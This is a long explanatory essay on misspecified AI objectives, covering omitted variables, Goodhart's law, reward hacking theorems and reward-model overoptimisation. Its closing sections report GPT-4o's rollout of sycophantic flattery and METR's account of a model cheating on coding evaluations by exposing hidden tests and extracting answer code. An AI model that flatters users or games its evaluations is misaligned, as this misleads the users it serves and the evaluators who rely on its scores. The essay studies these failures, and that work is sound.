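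Bao and colleagues point out that developers often treat disagreement between annotators as noise and remove the disputed examples before training starts. In a small trial, the researchers gave four models 91 prompts that involved conflicting aims, disagreement between legitimate interests or missing information. Only 13.7 per cent of the responses identified the difficulty and handled it properly, or 27.2 per cent if partial successes count. The researchers wrote the prompts to expose this weakness and call the trial a demonstration, so the figures don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. They also didn't test whether removing disputed examples had caused it.

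Another approach is to let people say that they can't choose. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, give an expert four possible responses to a pair of options: the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. Researchers usually discard pairs the expert can't rank, but Drago and colleagues keep them because an expert who can't choose between a fast drive and a safe one has revealed where two goals conflict. Their method learns a separate reward for each goal from all four kinds of response.

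This makes training harder. "Incomparable" should be the most likely response when one drive is much faster and the other much safer, regardless of their order, while "equivalent" should be most likely when the drives match on both goals. Drago and colleagues prove that no model that behaves this way can have a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl, so that every downhill path leads to the lowest level. Training may therefore settle on a poor set of rewards even when a better one exists. The designer also has to specify the number of goals, so the program can learn how an expert trades speed against safety only after somebody has recognised that both matter.

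## Variables the objective leaves out

A designer can give a goal the wrong weight or leave it out altogether. Suppose a taxi company has 12 units of money to divide between punctuality, comfort and the safety of cyclists. If it spends x₁, x₂ and x₃ on them, the true value of the result is

√x₁ + √x₂ + √x₃

The square roots mean that each extra unit spent on a goal helps less than the one before. An optimiser that gives the first two goals their correct weight of 1, but may have the wrong weight for cyclists, will divide the money like this:

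| Weight on cyclists | Division | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | (4, 4, 4) | 6.00 |
| 0.5 | (5.33, 5.33, 1.33) | 5.77 |
| 0.1 | (5.97, 5.97, 0.06) | 5.13 |
| 0 (left out) | (6, 6, 0) | 4.90 |

Halving the weight on cyclists loses 0.23, while leaving them out loses 1.10. The optimiser keeps spending something on cyclists at any positive weight, because the first small amount does so much good, but at zero weight it will move all of their money elsewhere for the slightest gain in comfort. A very small weight is almost as bad as none, though, and Knox and colleagues found crash penalties that were far too small, so listing every variable does not by itself prevent large losses.

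### A theorem about omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this problem in general. In their model, a person sets an objective for a robot that changes the world on her behalf. They assume that:

- She values several attributes of the world, and more of any of them is always better.
- The attributes compete, because a fixed limit applies to all of them together and raising any one uses up some of the room.
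- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The robot's objective includes only some of the attributes, and rises with each of those.
- The robot keeps improving its score towards the highest one possible.

The paper's first result is that if the robot settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

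This need not be a disaster, since the person may not care much about what she has lost. The main theorem gives the condition under which it must be one. For any level of true value, however low, the robot will eventually push true value below it if an omitted attribute's minimum is low enough. This holds for every incomplete objective if and only if, for each level of value, the possible states worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this condition means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

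The taxi company shows how the decline happens. Suppose it starts at (1, 1, 10), and its objective counts only punctuality and comfort:

| Division | Score on the objective | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 10) | 2.00 | 5.16 |
| (2, 2, 8) | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| (3, 3, 6) | 3.46 | 5.91 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| (5, 5, 2) | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| (6, 6, 0) | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The score and the true value rise together until (4, 4, 4), so a trial that ended at (3, 3, 6) would look like a complete success. Beyond (4, 4, 4), the score keeps rising while the true value falls below its starting value. If the company had begun at (4, 4, 4), the program would have done harm from the first step.

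The damage here stops at 4.90, because spending can't go below zero. The theorem's unlimited losses require something that can get very much worse.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that the attributes compete. If cyclists' safety had its own budget that the program couldn't touch, the program couldn't gain by neglecting it. If smoother driving made passengers more comfortable and cyclists safer, a program that optimized only for comfort would help both.

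Even when attributes compete, omitting one may be harmless. If true value were x₁ + x₂ + x₃, every division of the 12 units would be worth 12, so the loss to cyclists would always equal the gain to passengers. A high enough minimum for the omitted attribute also prevents disaster. If a regulator made the company spend at least 0.1 units on cyclists, the program would finish at (5.95, 5.95, 0.1), worth 5.19, slightly better than the start. Similarly, the cooling program that DeepMind and Google tested counted only energy in its objective, while fixed limits kept the buildings cool.

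The theorem suggests that choosing the most important attributes isn't enough, though it doesn't imply that every incomplete objective is harmful or show how soon the harm begins. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content, whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. They tried every pair of these as the objective, and each pair eventually left the designer worse off than at the start.

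They propose two remedies. One is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute at its current level, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. For the taxi company, this would be safe but useless, because 10 units would be reserved for cyclists and (1, 1) is already the best way to divide the remaining 2.

The other remedy is to change the objective as the work proceeds, so that it always includes the attributes where a small increase would add the most value. At (1, 1, 10), a small increase in spending on punctuality or comfort adds true value at a rate of 0.5 per unit, compared with 0.16 for cyclists. At (4, 4, 4), the rate is 0.25 for all three, so the company should stop the program there. This method requires a robot that wastes nothing and works slowly enough for people to react. If the robot might destroy much of something valuable for a tiny gain in its score, the only way to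 guarantee no loss is to switch it off at once.

Combining the remedies works better still. The objective includes only the attribute where a little more would do the most good and the one where it would do the least, and the robot holds everything else fixed. The company would move from (1, 1, 10) to (5.5, 1, 5.5), then to (3.25, 3.25, 5.5), and so on towards (4, 4, 4). But someone has to know what all the attributes are to protect or compare them, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that protecting a large and unknown set is difficult.

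### Paying people for the part that can be measured

Economists had already studied this problem in employment. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that an employee has interests of her own, while an AI system has only the objective that people program into it. The system's aims can still conflict with those of the people who program it, because nobody can specify that objective completely.

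*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to teach what the tests covered.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports the opponents under certain conditions. In its main version, a teacher cares how much she works in total but not how she divides her effort. Suppose she is willing to work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage, and the value of her work to the school is the hours she spends on test skills multiplied by the hours she spends on curiosity. She has no reason to favour either task, so she will split her time evenly if the school asks, which gives a value of 20 × 20 = 400. If the school adds even a small bonus for test scores, an hour on test skills pays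 more than an hour on curiosity, so she spends all her time on test skills. Even if the bonus persuades her to work 50 hours, the value is 50 × 0 = 0.

The best contract can therefore be a fixed wage, even when the school has a good measure of test skills and the teacher responds strongly to money. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete with it for attention. Attention here corresponds to the company's 12 units of money.

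Besides adjusting pay, employers can give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another, so that a bonus for the measurable tasks doesn't draw effort away from the others. They can also forbid distractions. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a salesperson on commission can safely have more freedom to do personal business at work than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to sell.

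"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) cites some evidence from existing firms. Electronics companies tend to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, when parts of the job are hard to measure. Franchise owners have strong incentives, while managers of identical company-owned stores receive no incentive pay. These patterns fit the paper's theory but don't rule out other explanations, such as how much risk employees are willing to bear.

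*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the model to AI. A designer may think of fetching coffee as one task when it is two, fetching the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. In a self-driving car, speed is easy to reward, but making room for other drivers is hard to reward reliably. The paper suggests that a designer may need to weaken the reward for speed so that the less reliable reward for making room can still have an effect.

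This lesson applies only partly to programs. A fixed wage works for the teacher because she will do the unmeasured work anyway, out of habit, pride or a liking for children. A program that learns only from reward has no such motive. If the taxi gets no reward for courtesy, halving its reward for speed doesn't change its best policy. Weakening one reward helps only when another reward, or a fixed rule, covers what the first leaves out.

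### What fills the gaps in a contract

Legal scholars and economists have long recognised that people can rarely write a contract that specifies what each side owes in every possible situation. The parties fail to think of some situations and find others too costly to describe. They also leave out terms because a court couldn't check them, or because they expect to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers leave gaps in reward functions for much the same reasons. They consider these gaps routine and largely unavoidable, and think researchers should therefore work out how to design well in spite of them.

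Incomplete contracts between people still work surprisingly well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but neither side means that the seller must deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

The main example in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. It learns a path while the room is empty, and later someone puts a vase of water in the way. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward doesn't include vases. A person paid for each box would walk around the vase, even if their contract didn't mention vases either.

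A worker avoids breaking a vase that her contract doesn't mention because the contract has implied terms as well as written ones. If she broke it, her employer might make her pay for the damage or dismiss her, and other people might hear about it and not hire her. She might also feel guilty or incompetent. Both sides know when they sign that courts and customs give them a shared way to settle questions the contract leaves open, so the employer can forget to mention vases without much risk.

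Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will also need to draw on norms outside the reward function. They think a robot would need to work out what the people around it would regard as part of the job, because programming in a particular community's values is as impossible as writing a complete contract.

This account of what the robot lacks is plausible, but it combines a person's knowledge that breaking the vase would be wrong with her reasons to care. A robot could get that knowledge from descriptions of how people behave and still break the vase, unless its training also gave it a reason to act on what it knew.

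Their other suggestion is to widen the objective. An owner gains or loses from everything that affects the value of her business, so economists sometimes recommend selling a firm to the person whose decisions matter most. By analogy, a program that labels photographs for a social network could be rewarded for the network's size, advertising revenue and reputation as well as for accurate labels. An offensive label would then probably lower the program's reward even if nobody had thought to forbid it. But this wider objective counts only harm that eventually reaches the firm, so it would still leave out harm to a cyclist who is frightened by a taxi and never complains.

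### A hospital algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need one most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product that predicted the cost of a patient's care and used that prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed.

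The difference matters because health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of care. One gets all of it, while the other has trouble reaching a clinic and gets half. A program that predicts their costs perfectly will score them at $10,000 and $5,000, so the place will go to the patient who already gets more care. More accurate predictions wouldn't help, because the predictions are already correct.

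The researchers had the software's scores and the patients' medical records, so they could compare people with the same score. Their main sample contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, hospital patients with scores at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, while doctors helped decide about those from the 55th to the 96th. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that, among patients the software classed as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients.

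The researchers simulated a fairer selection to estimate the effect on who received help. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, they replaced patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* reports that this would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

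This is strong evidence that omitting a variable can do harm on a large scale, because the researchers could see both what the software predicted and how ill people were. The harm came from sorting patients by a number that left out their access to care, without any optimiser exploiting a loophole. The study gives some reason for optimism, since the omitted variable was in the hospital's own records. The researchers tested several alternative predictions by how far each reduced the difference in illness between Black and white patients with the same score. However, a count of chronic illnesses is an incomplete measure of need, since it misses undiagnosed illness.

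### Bail, and what else judges might care about

In the hospital study, researchers looked for a variable that the software had omitted. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by contrast, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) found that a program could outperform judges, then asked whether it appeared to do so only because it ignored other things the judges cared about.

When police arrest someone in New York City, a judge may have to decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. State law requires judges to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to return to court. The study covered 758,027 such decisions from 2008 to 2013. The researchers trained a program to predict failures to appear from defendants' ages, current charges and criminal records, then tested it on 110,938 cases it hadn't seen.

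The judges had released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the program put in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56.3 per cent of those released failed to appear. In a simulation, releasing the same number of people in order of predicted risk cut failures to appear by 24.7 per cent. The city could instead have kept failures at the same level while jailing about 42 per cent fewer people.

Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them, so the researchers estimated this from similar defendants who went free. They also tested the extreme assumption that everyone jailed by the most lenient fifth of judges would have failed to appear. The program's reduction in failures was then 58 per cent as large as in the main estimate, so the missing outcomes can't explain all of its advantage.

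The other difficulty is what Kleinberg and colleagues call *omitted-payoff bias*. A program may predict one outcome better than people do and still make worse decisions, because the people were also pursuing other aims. Judges might worry more about violence than about missed court dates, for example. The researchers checked by ranking defendants only by their risk of failing to appear, and measuring what happened to other outcomes with the release rate unchanged:

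| Outcome | Change compared with the judges |
|---|---|
| Failure to appear | −24.7% |
| Any new arrest | −11.1% |
| Arrest for a violent crime | −15% |
| Arrest for murder, rape or robbery | −13.3% |

All of these fell because the defendants most likely to miss court were also more likely to commit other crimes. In the terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, these outcomes did not compete, so improving one improved the rest. Leaving the most serious crimes out of the objective still limited how far they fell, since a program trained directly on them could have cut them by 57.3 per cent.

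The researchers also considered race. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9 per cent of the people judges jailed and 90.1 per cent of those the program would have jailed. When the researchers stopped the program from jailing more Black or more Hispanic defendants than the judges had, it kept almost all of its advantage. The published version, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), concludes that a program could reduce crime and racial disparities at the same time.

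Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because the law gives judges a narrow task. They warn against extending their conclusions about bail to sentencing, which looks similar but also involves deterrence, retribution and remorse. Nobody records these, so a program that predicted reoffending better than a judge might still give worse sentences.

Even for bail, Kleinberg and colleagues had no data on defendants' jobs or families, which a judge might consider for reasons other than risk. They relied instead on a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia that gave guidelines based on statistical predictions to 8 of 16 judges, chosen at random. Those judges changed their decisions to follow the guidelines more closely. The researchers argue that judges who were already balancing all their aims well would have ignored the guidelines.

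Later research weakens this argument. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 50 per cent. Albright thinks the recommendations protect judges' reputations, because a judge can point to the algorithm if someone they release commits a violent crime. If so, judges may follow advice because it makes mistakes less damaging to them, even if it ignores something else they value. Their reputations would also be a payoff that the earlier study left out.

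*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could overrule an algorithm. When they did, 90 per cent did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. This supports the original finding that judges predict badly. But the study measured how accurately judges predicted misconduct, so it can't show whether they had some other good reason to overrule the algorithm. Researchers could test for a missing variable only because they knew it might be missing.

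### Variables nobody foresaw

The statistician Leonard Savage, who developed an influential theory of rational choice, recognized a version of this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His theory seems to require a person to consider everything that could ever happen and choose one plan for her whole life. Savage called the complete description of these possibilities the *grand world*, and accepted that nobody could use it even to plan a picnic. In practice, people use *small worlds*, which ignore most distinctions between situations.

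In a small world, an outcome such as "she catches her flight" is a gamble, because it covers both days when the flight is pleasant and days when the airline loses her luggage. A small world gives the right answer if the value assigned to each outcome equals the probability-weighted average value of everything it covers.

Leaving a variable out of the objective matters when the variable affects some options more than others. In the taxi passenger's original small world, the ring road was worth 1 and the short cut 0.9. If she has overlooked a strike that will cancel 20 per cent of flights, the routes are worth 0.8 and 0.72, so she should still take the ring road. But if she has overlooked a burst water main that closes the ring road one day in five, the ring road is worth 0.8 and the short cut is still worth 0.9, so she has picked the wrong route.

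Savage had no general rule for choosing a good small world and thought the choice was largely a matter of judgement and experience. This leaves a gap in any argument that a utility function is useful because it exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem guarantees a function only over the outcomes somebody has listed, and that list may be inadequate.

A defender of objective functions can reply that a model can allow for dangers it doesn't list. Builders add a margin to their budgets without knowing what will go wrong. Similarly, a passenger can leave ten minutes early to protect herself against delays she hasn't foreseen, such as a burst pipe or a parade.

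The taxi company could do something similar. Suppose its program starts at (1, 1, 10) again, and its objective still counts only punctuality and comfort. This time the designer subtracts a charge, c, for every unit of money that the program takes from anything else:

√x₁ + √x₂ − c(x₁ + x₂ − 2)

With a charge of 0.25, the program stops at (4, 4, 4), the best possible division, although its objective doesn't include cyclists. With a charge of 0.2, it takes everything, and with a charge of 0.5, it takes nothing. Any charge between about 0.21 and 0.5 leaves the company better off than at the start. The designer therefore needs only a rough idea of how valuable the things left out of the objective are.

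This reply works well when people can see that the program is using something up, as they can with money, but less well when the loss isn't recorded in the accounts. A taxi that saves time by passing closer to cyclists takes nothing from any budget, so the charge would never apply.

Researchers have proposed penalising a robot for any large effect on its surroundings. This would probably stop a robot that is carrying boxes from breaking a vase in its path, but it can also be too strict. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask what should happen if the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, and the robot can't deliver it in time without breaking the vase. Most people would want the robot to break it. But if the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods and hinder their recovery, they might prefer to wait. No single penalty would be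 right in both cases, so the robot would have to know what the vase meant to the people in the room to decide whether to break it.

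## What happens when a measurable stand-in is maximised

An objective that covers everything that matters can still go wrong, because designers often have to measure a goal by a proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. *Goodhart's law*, as people now usually state it, is that a measure stops being reliable once somebody aims for it.

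The law covers at least four different failures, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant classified in 2018. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises their scheme. Some are merely disappointing, while others leave people worse off than before they started optimising.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Suppose a taxi company tries 100 driving policies for a week each and keeps the one with the fewest hard stops. The winner is probably a good policy, but it probably also had an easy week. This is selection on noise, or *regressional* Goodhart. If the policies' quality and luck both follow a bell curve, the winner's expected true advantage is

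observed advantage × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of luck)

If quality and luck vary equally, and the winning policy has ten fewer stops than average, quality accounts for about five of the ten. The company should expect more stops from that policy next week, but it is still the best choice.

A proxy can also work over the range people have seen and fail beyond it, which is called *extremal* Goodhart. If drivers usually leave between half a metre and two metres when they pass a cyclist, wider gaps will be safer in the company's records, but a taxi that maximised the gap would drive into oncoming traffic.

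In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated only because something else affects both. At a taxi company, cars with low repair bills might have fewer crashes because careful drivers crash less and cause less wear. If the company cut its repair budget to prevent crashes, its drivers would be no more careful and their brakes would be worse.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone deliberately games the measure. A driver who gets a bonus for smooth driving might discover that the sensor stops recording for a minute after a restart, and restart it before every busy junction. The count would then not even measure how often he braked.

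### Rare but enormous errors

Random error in a score does not necessarily make choosing a higher score harmful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that if true quality and an independent error are both normally distributed, expected quality always rises with the measured score.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error, and shows that the effect of maximising the measure depends on how the error is distributed. If the error is normally distributed, Goodhart's law is very weak. But if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than huge successes, and the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

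Suppose one taxi in 1,000 has a faulty sensor that adds a large random number to its safety score. If the company picks the highest-scoring of ten taxis, there is a 99 per cent chance that all ten sensors work, so it will probably get a good one. If it picks the highest-scoring of 10,000, it will almost certainly get the taxi whose sensor adds the most. That taxi drives no better than average, so the company will probably do worse than if it had picked from ten.

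### Why a completely safe proxy is rare

A designer might hope to find a proxy that no amount of optimisation could turn against her. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *unhackable* if raising it can never lower the true reward. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected totals that a policy π earns under two reward functions. The functions are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

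J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. It either cleans a room or leaves it alone:

| True value (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | No |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | Yes, because the attic alone outscores the other two rooms together |
| (1, 1.5, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | No |
| (1, 1.5, 3) | (1, 1, 1) | Yes, because the attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen, which is worth more |

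The safe proxies are no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Under the proxy (1, 1, 0), cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, scores 0.5, while always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0. The owner values these policies at 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This holds in every finite environment with Markov rewards, provided the agent may follow any policy, including random ones.

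The proof is short for an agent that can toss a coin at the start and stick with the result. Suppose the true reward and the proxy never rank two policies in opposite orders, and share a best policy and a worst one. Suppose also that some other policy is as good as a 60 per cent chance of the best policy (and otherwise the worst) on the true reward, but only as good as a 40 per cent chance on the proxy. A 50 per cent chance would then be worse than that policy on the true reward and better on the proxy, which contradicts the first assumption. The two percentages must therefore match for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

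Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion for agents without memory. It still holds when considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or when requiring the agent to be nearly predictable. But if the agent is restricted to a finite list of policies, at least two of which lead to different behaviour, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does.

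Unlike the theorem about omitted attributes, this result doesn't assume that goals compete, but it also doesn't show how much harm to expect. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. Under it, a reward for washing dishes is hackable if some policy would neglect the dishes and solve climate change, even though a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find that policy.

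*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. A proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if maximising it gives a worse result than a reference policy. The company that divided 12 units of money ended with a true value of 4.90 because its objective ignored cyclists. By this definition, that result is a failure if the company started at 5.16, but an improvement if it started by spending everything on cyclists, which is worth 3.46.

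### The over-optimisation curve

Gao and colleagues measured how far a reward model's score can be optimised before the optimisation starts to do harm. Reward models are normally trained on people's comparisons of answers. Because collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons. They could then optimise a small model's score and check the large model's score, the *gold reward*, at every stage.

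One way to optimise is *best-of-n*, in which a language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The more answers it chooses from, the further its output moves from the original model's. The standard measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold reward followed the curve

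R = d(α − βd)

Here α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how fast the proxy's faults take over. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β), so that is where the gold reward peaks. At twice that distance, it is back where it started. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
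| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to the original results.

For reinforcement learning, the curve was R = d(α − β log d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-n did for a similar change in score, so a distance limit that suits one method may be too loose or too strict for the other.

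Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer.

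Gao and colleagues used a model as their gold reward, so their experiment did not measure any gap between the answers people choose and what they actually want. They also thought their language models were too weak to game the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

### What newer experiments find

Those experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now several generations old. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that newer methods that train a language model on comparisons, without a separate reward model, produce the same curve as reinforcement learning. The study used GPT-4's judgements in place of people's. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

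Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy could reach when choosing from up to 8,192 answers. This peak rose in line with √(log M). The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation when the comparisons had no errors and about 95 to 96 per cent when they did, though a plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy's results about equally well.

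Growth of this kind is very slow. If the formula held far beyond the tested range, repeating the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion.

Aouad and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the divergence, σ is how much answers vary in quality, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. If K is the smaller term, the designer could gain by optimising further. If the other term is smaller, the proxy doesn't contain enough information to justify more optimisation.

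These results suggest that the problem has persisted across changes of model and training method. But the answers came from a model with only 4 billion parameters, and nobody trained it against the proxies. For larger systems, the best evidence here comes from products and evaluations.

### Ranking tweets by engagement

In 2023 Twitter chose which tweets to show people by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how well this served 806 American users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The participants then answered questions about all these tweets, which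 were shown in random order.

| Outcome | Effect of the algorithm, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| The reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |

Engagement was a bad proxy for what users said they wanted from political tweets, but a slightly useful one overall, under the looser definition of hacking and compared with showing the latest tweets. It may have been a better proxy for what Twitter wanted, since the company's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

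Optimising for what people say they want also has faults. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell. But hostility fell almost entirely because users saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. They had only about 20 tweets per person to re-rank, so a platform with millions might do better.

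Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of the same platform, by then called X, in autumn 2024. Posts from the accounts users followed tended to express those users' stated values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with users' stated values. A second study found a similar pattern for Democrats but a very small positive correlation for Republicans.

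Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are partly responsible. People liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well. X may give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so if people reply to posts to argue with them, the algorithm will show them more such posts. The researchers say this explanation still needs a causal test, and only 149 participants provided the data on individual engagement.

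### A chatbot that tried too hard to please

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing it. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, reproduced in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

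Adding a useful signal to a reward can still favour flattery if the signal has too much weight. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main reward and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If ratings have 20 per cent of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 7.4 to 6.6. At 50 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.5. The ranking reverses when ratings pass one third of the weight, so a developer who tried only smaller weights would not see it happen.

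OpenAI had several checks, but most shared the same weakness. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases tested for flattery. In trials, users seemed to like the new version, but OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had just trained the model to earn. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because the trial results were good.

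This is OpenAI's own early assessment. It gives no weights and doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes, such as greater use of what the model remembered about each user. It is still credible, partly because it is unflattering to the company. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems it can't measure precisely, even if its metrics are good.

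### A test that a model could cheat

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had trouble measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

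In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the estimate depended mainly on how it scored these attempts:

| How METR scores cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
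|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of these methods shows how Sol would have performed if it couldn't cheat. Scoring cheating as failure penalises Sol on tasks it might have completed honestly, while scoring it as success credits Sol with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

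METR was measuring Sol, not training it to score highly. METR doesn't establish where the habit came from, and notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how much a model cheats. Training on automatic checks is a plausible cause, since it rewards any solution that passes. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### Moderate pressure

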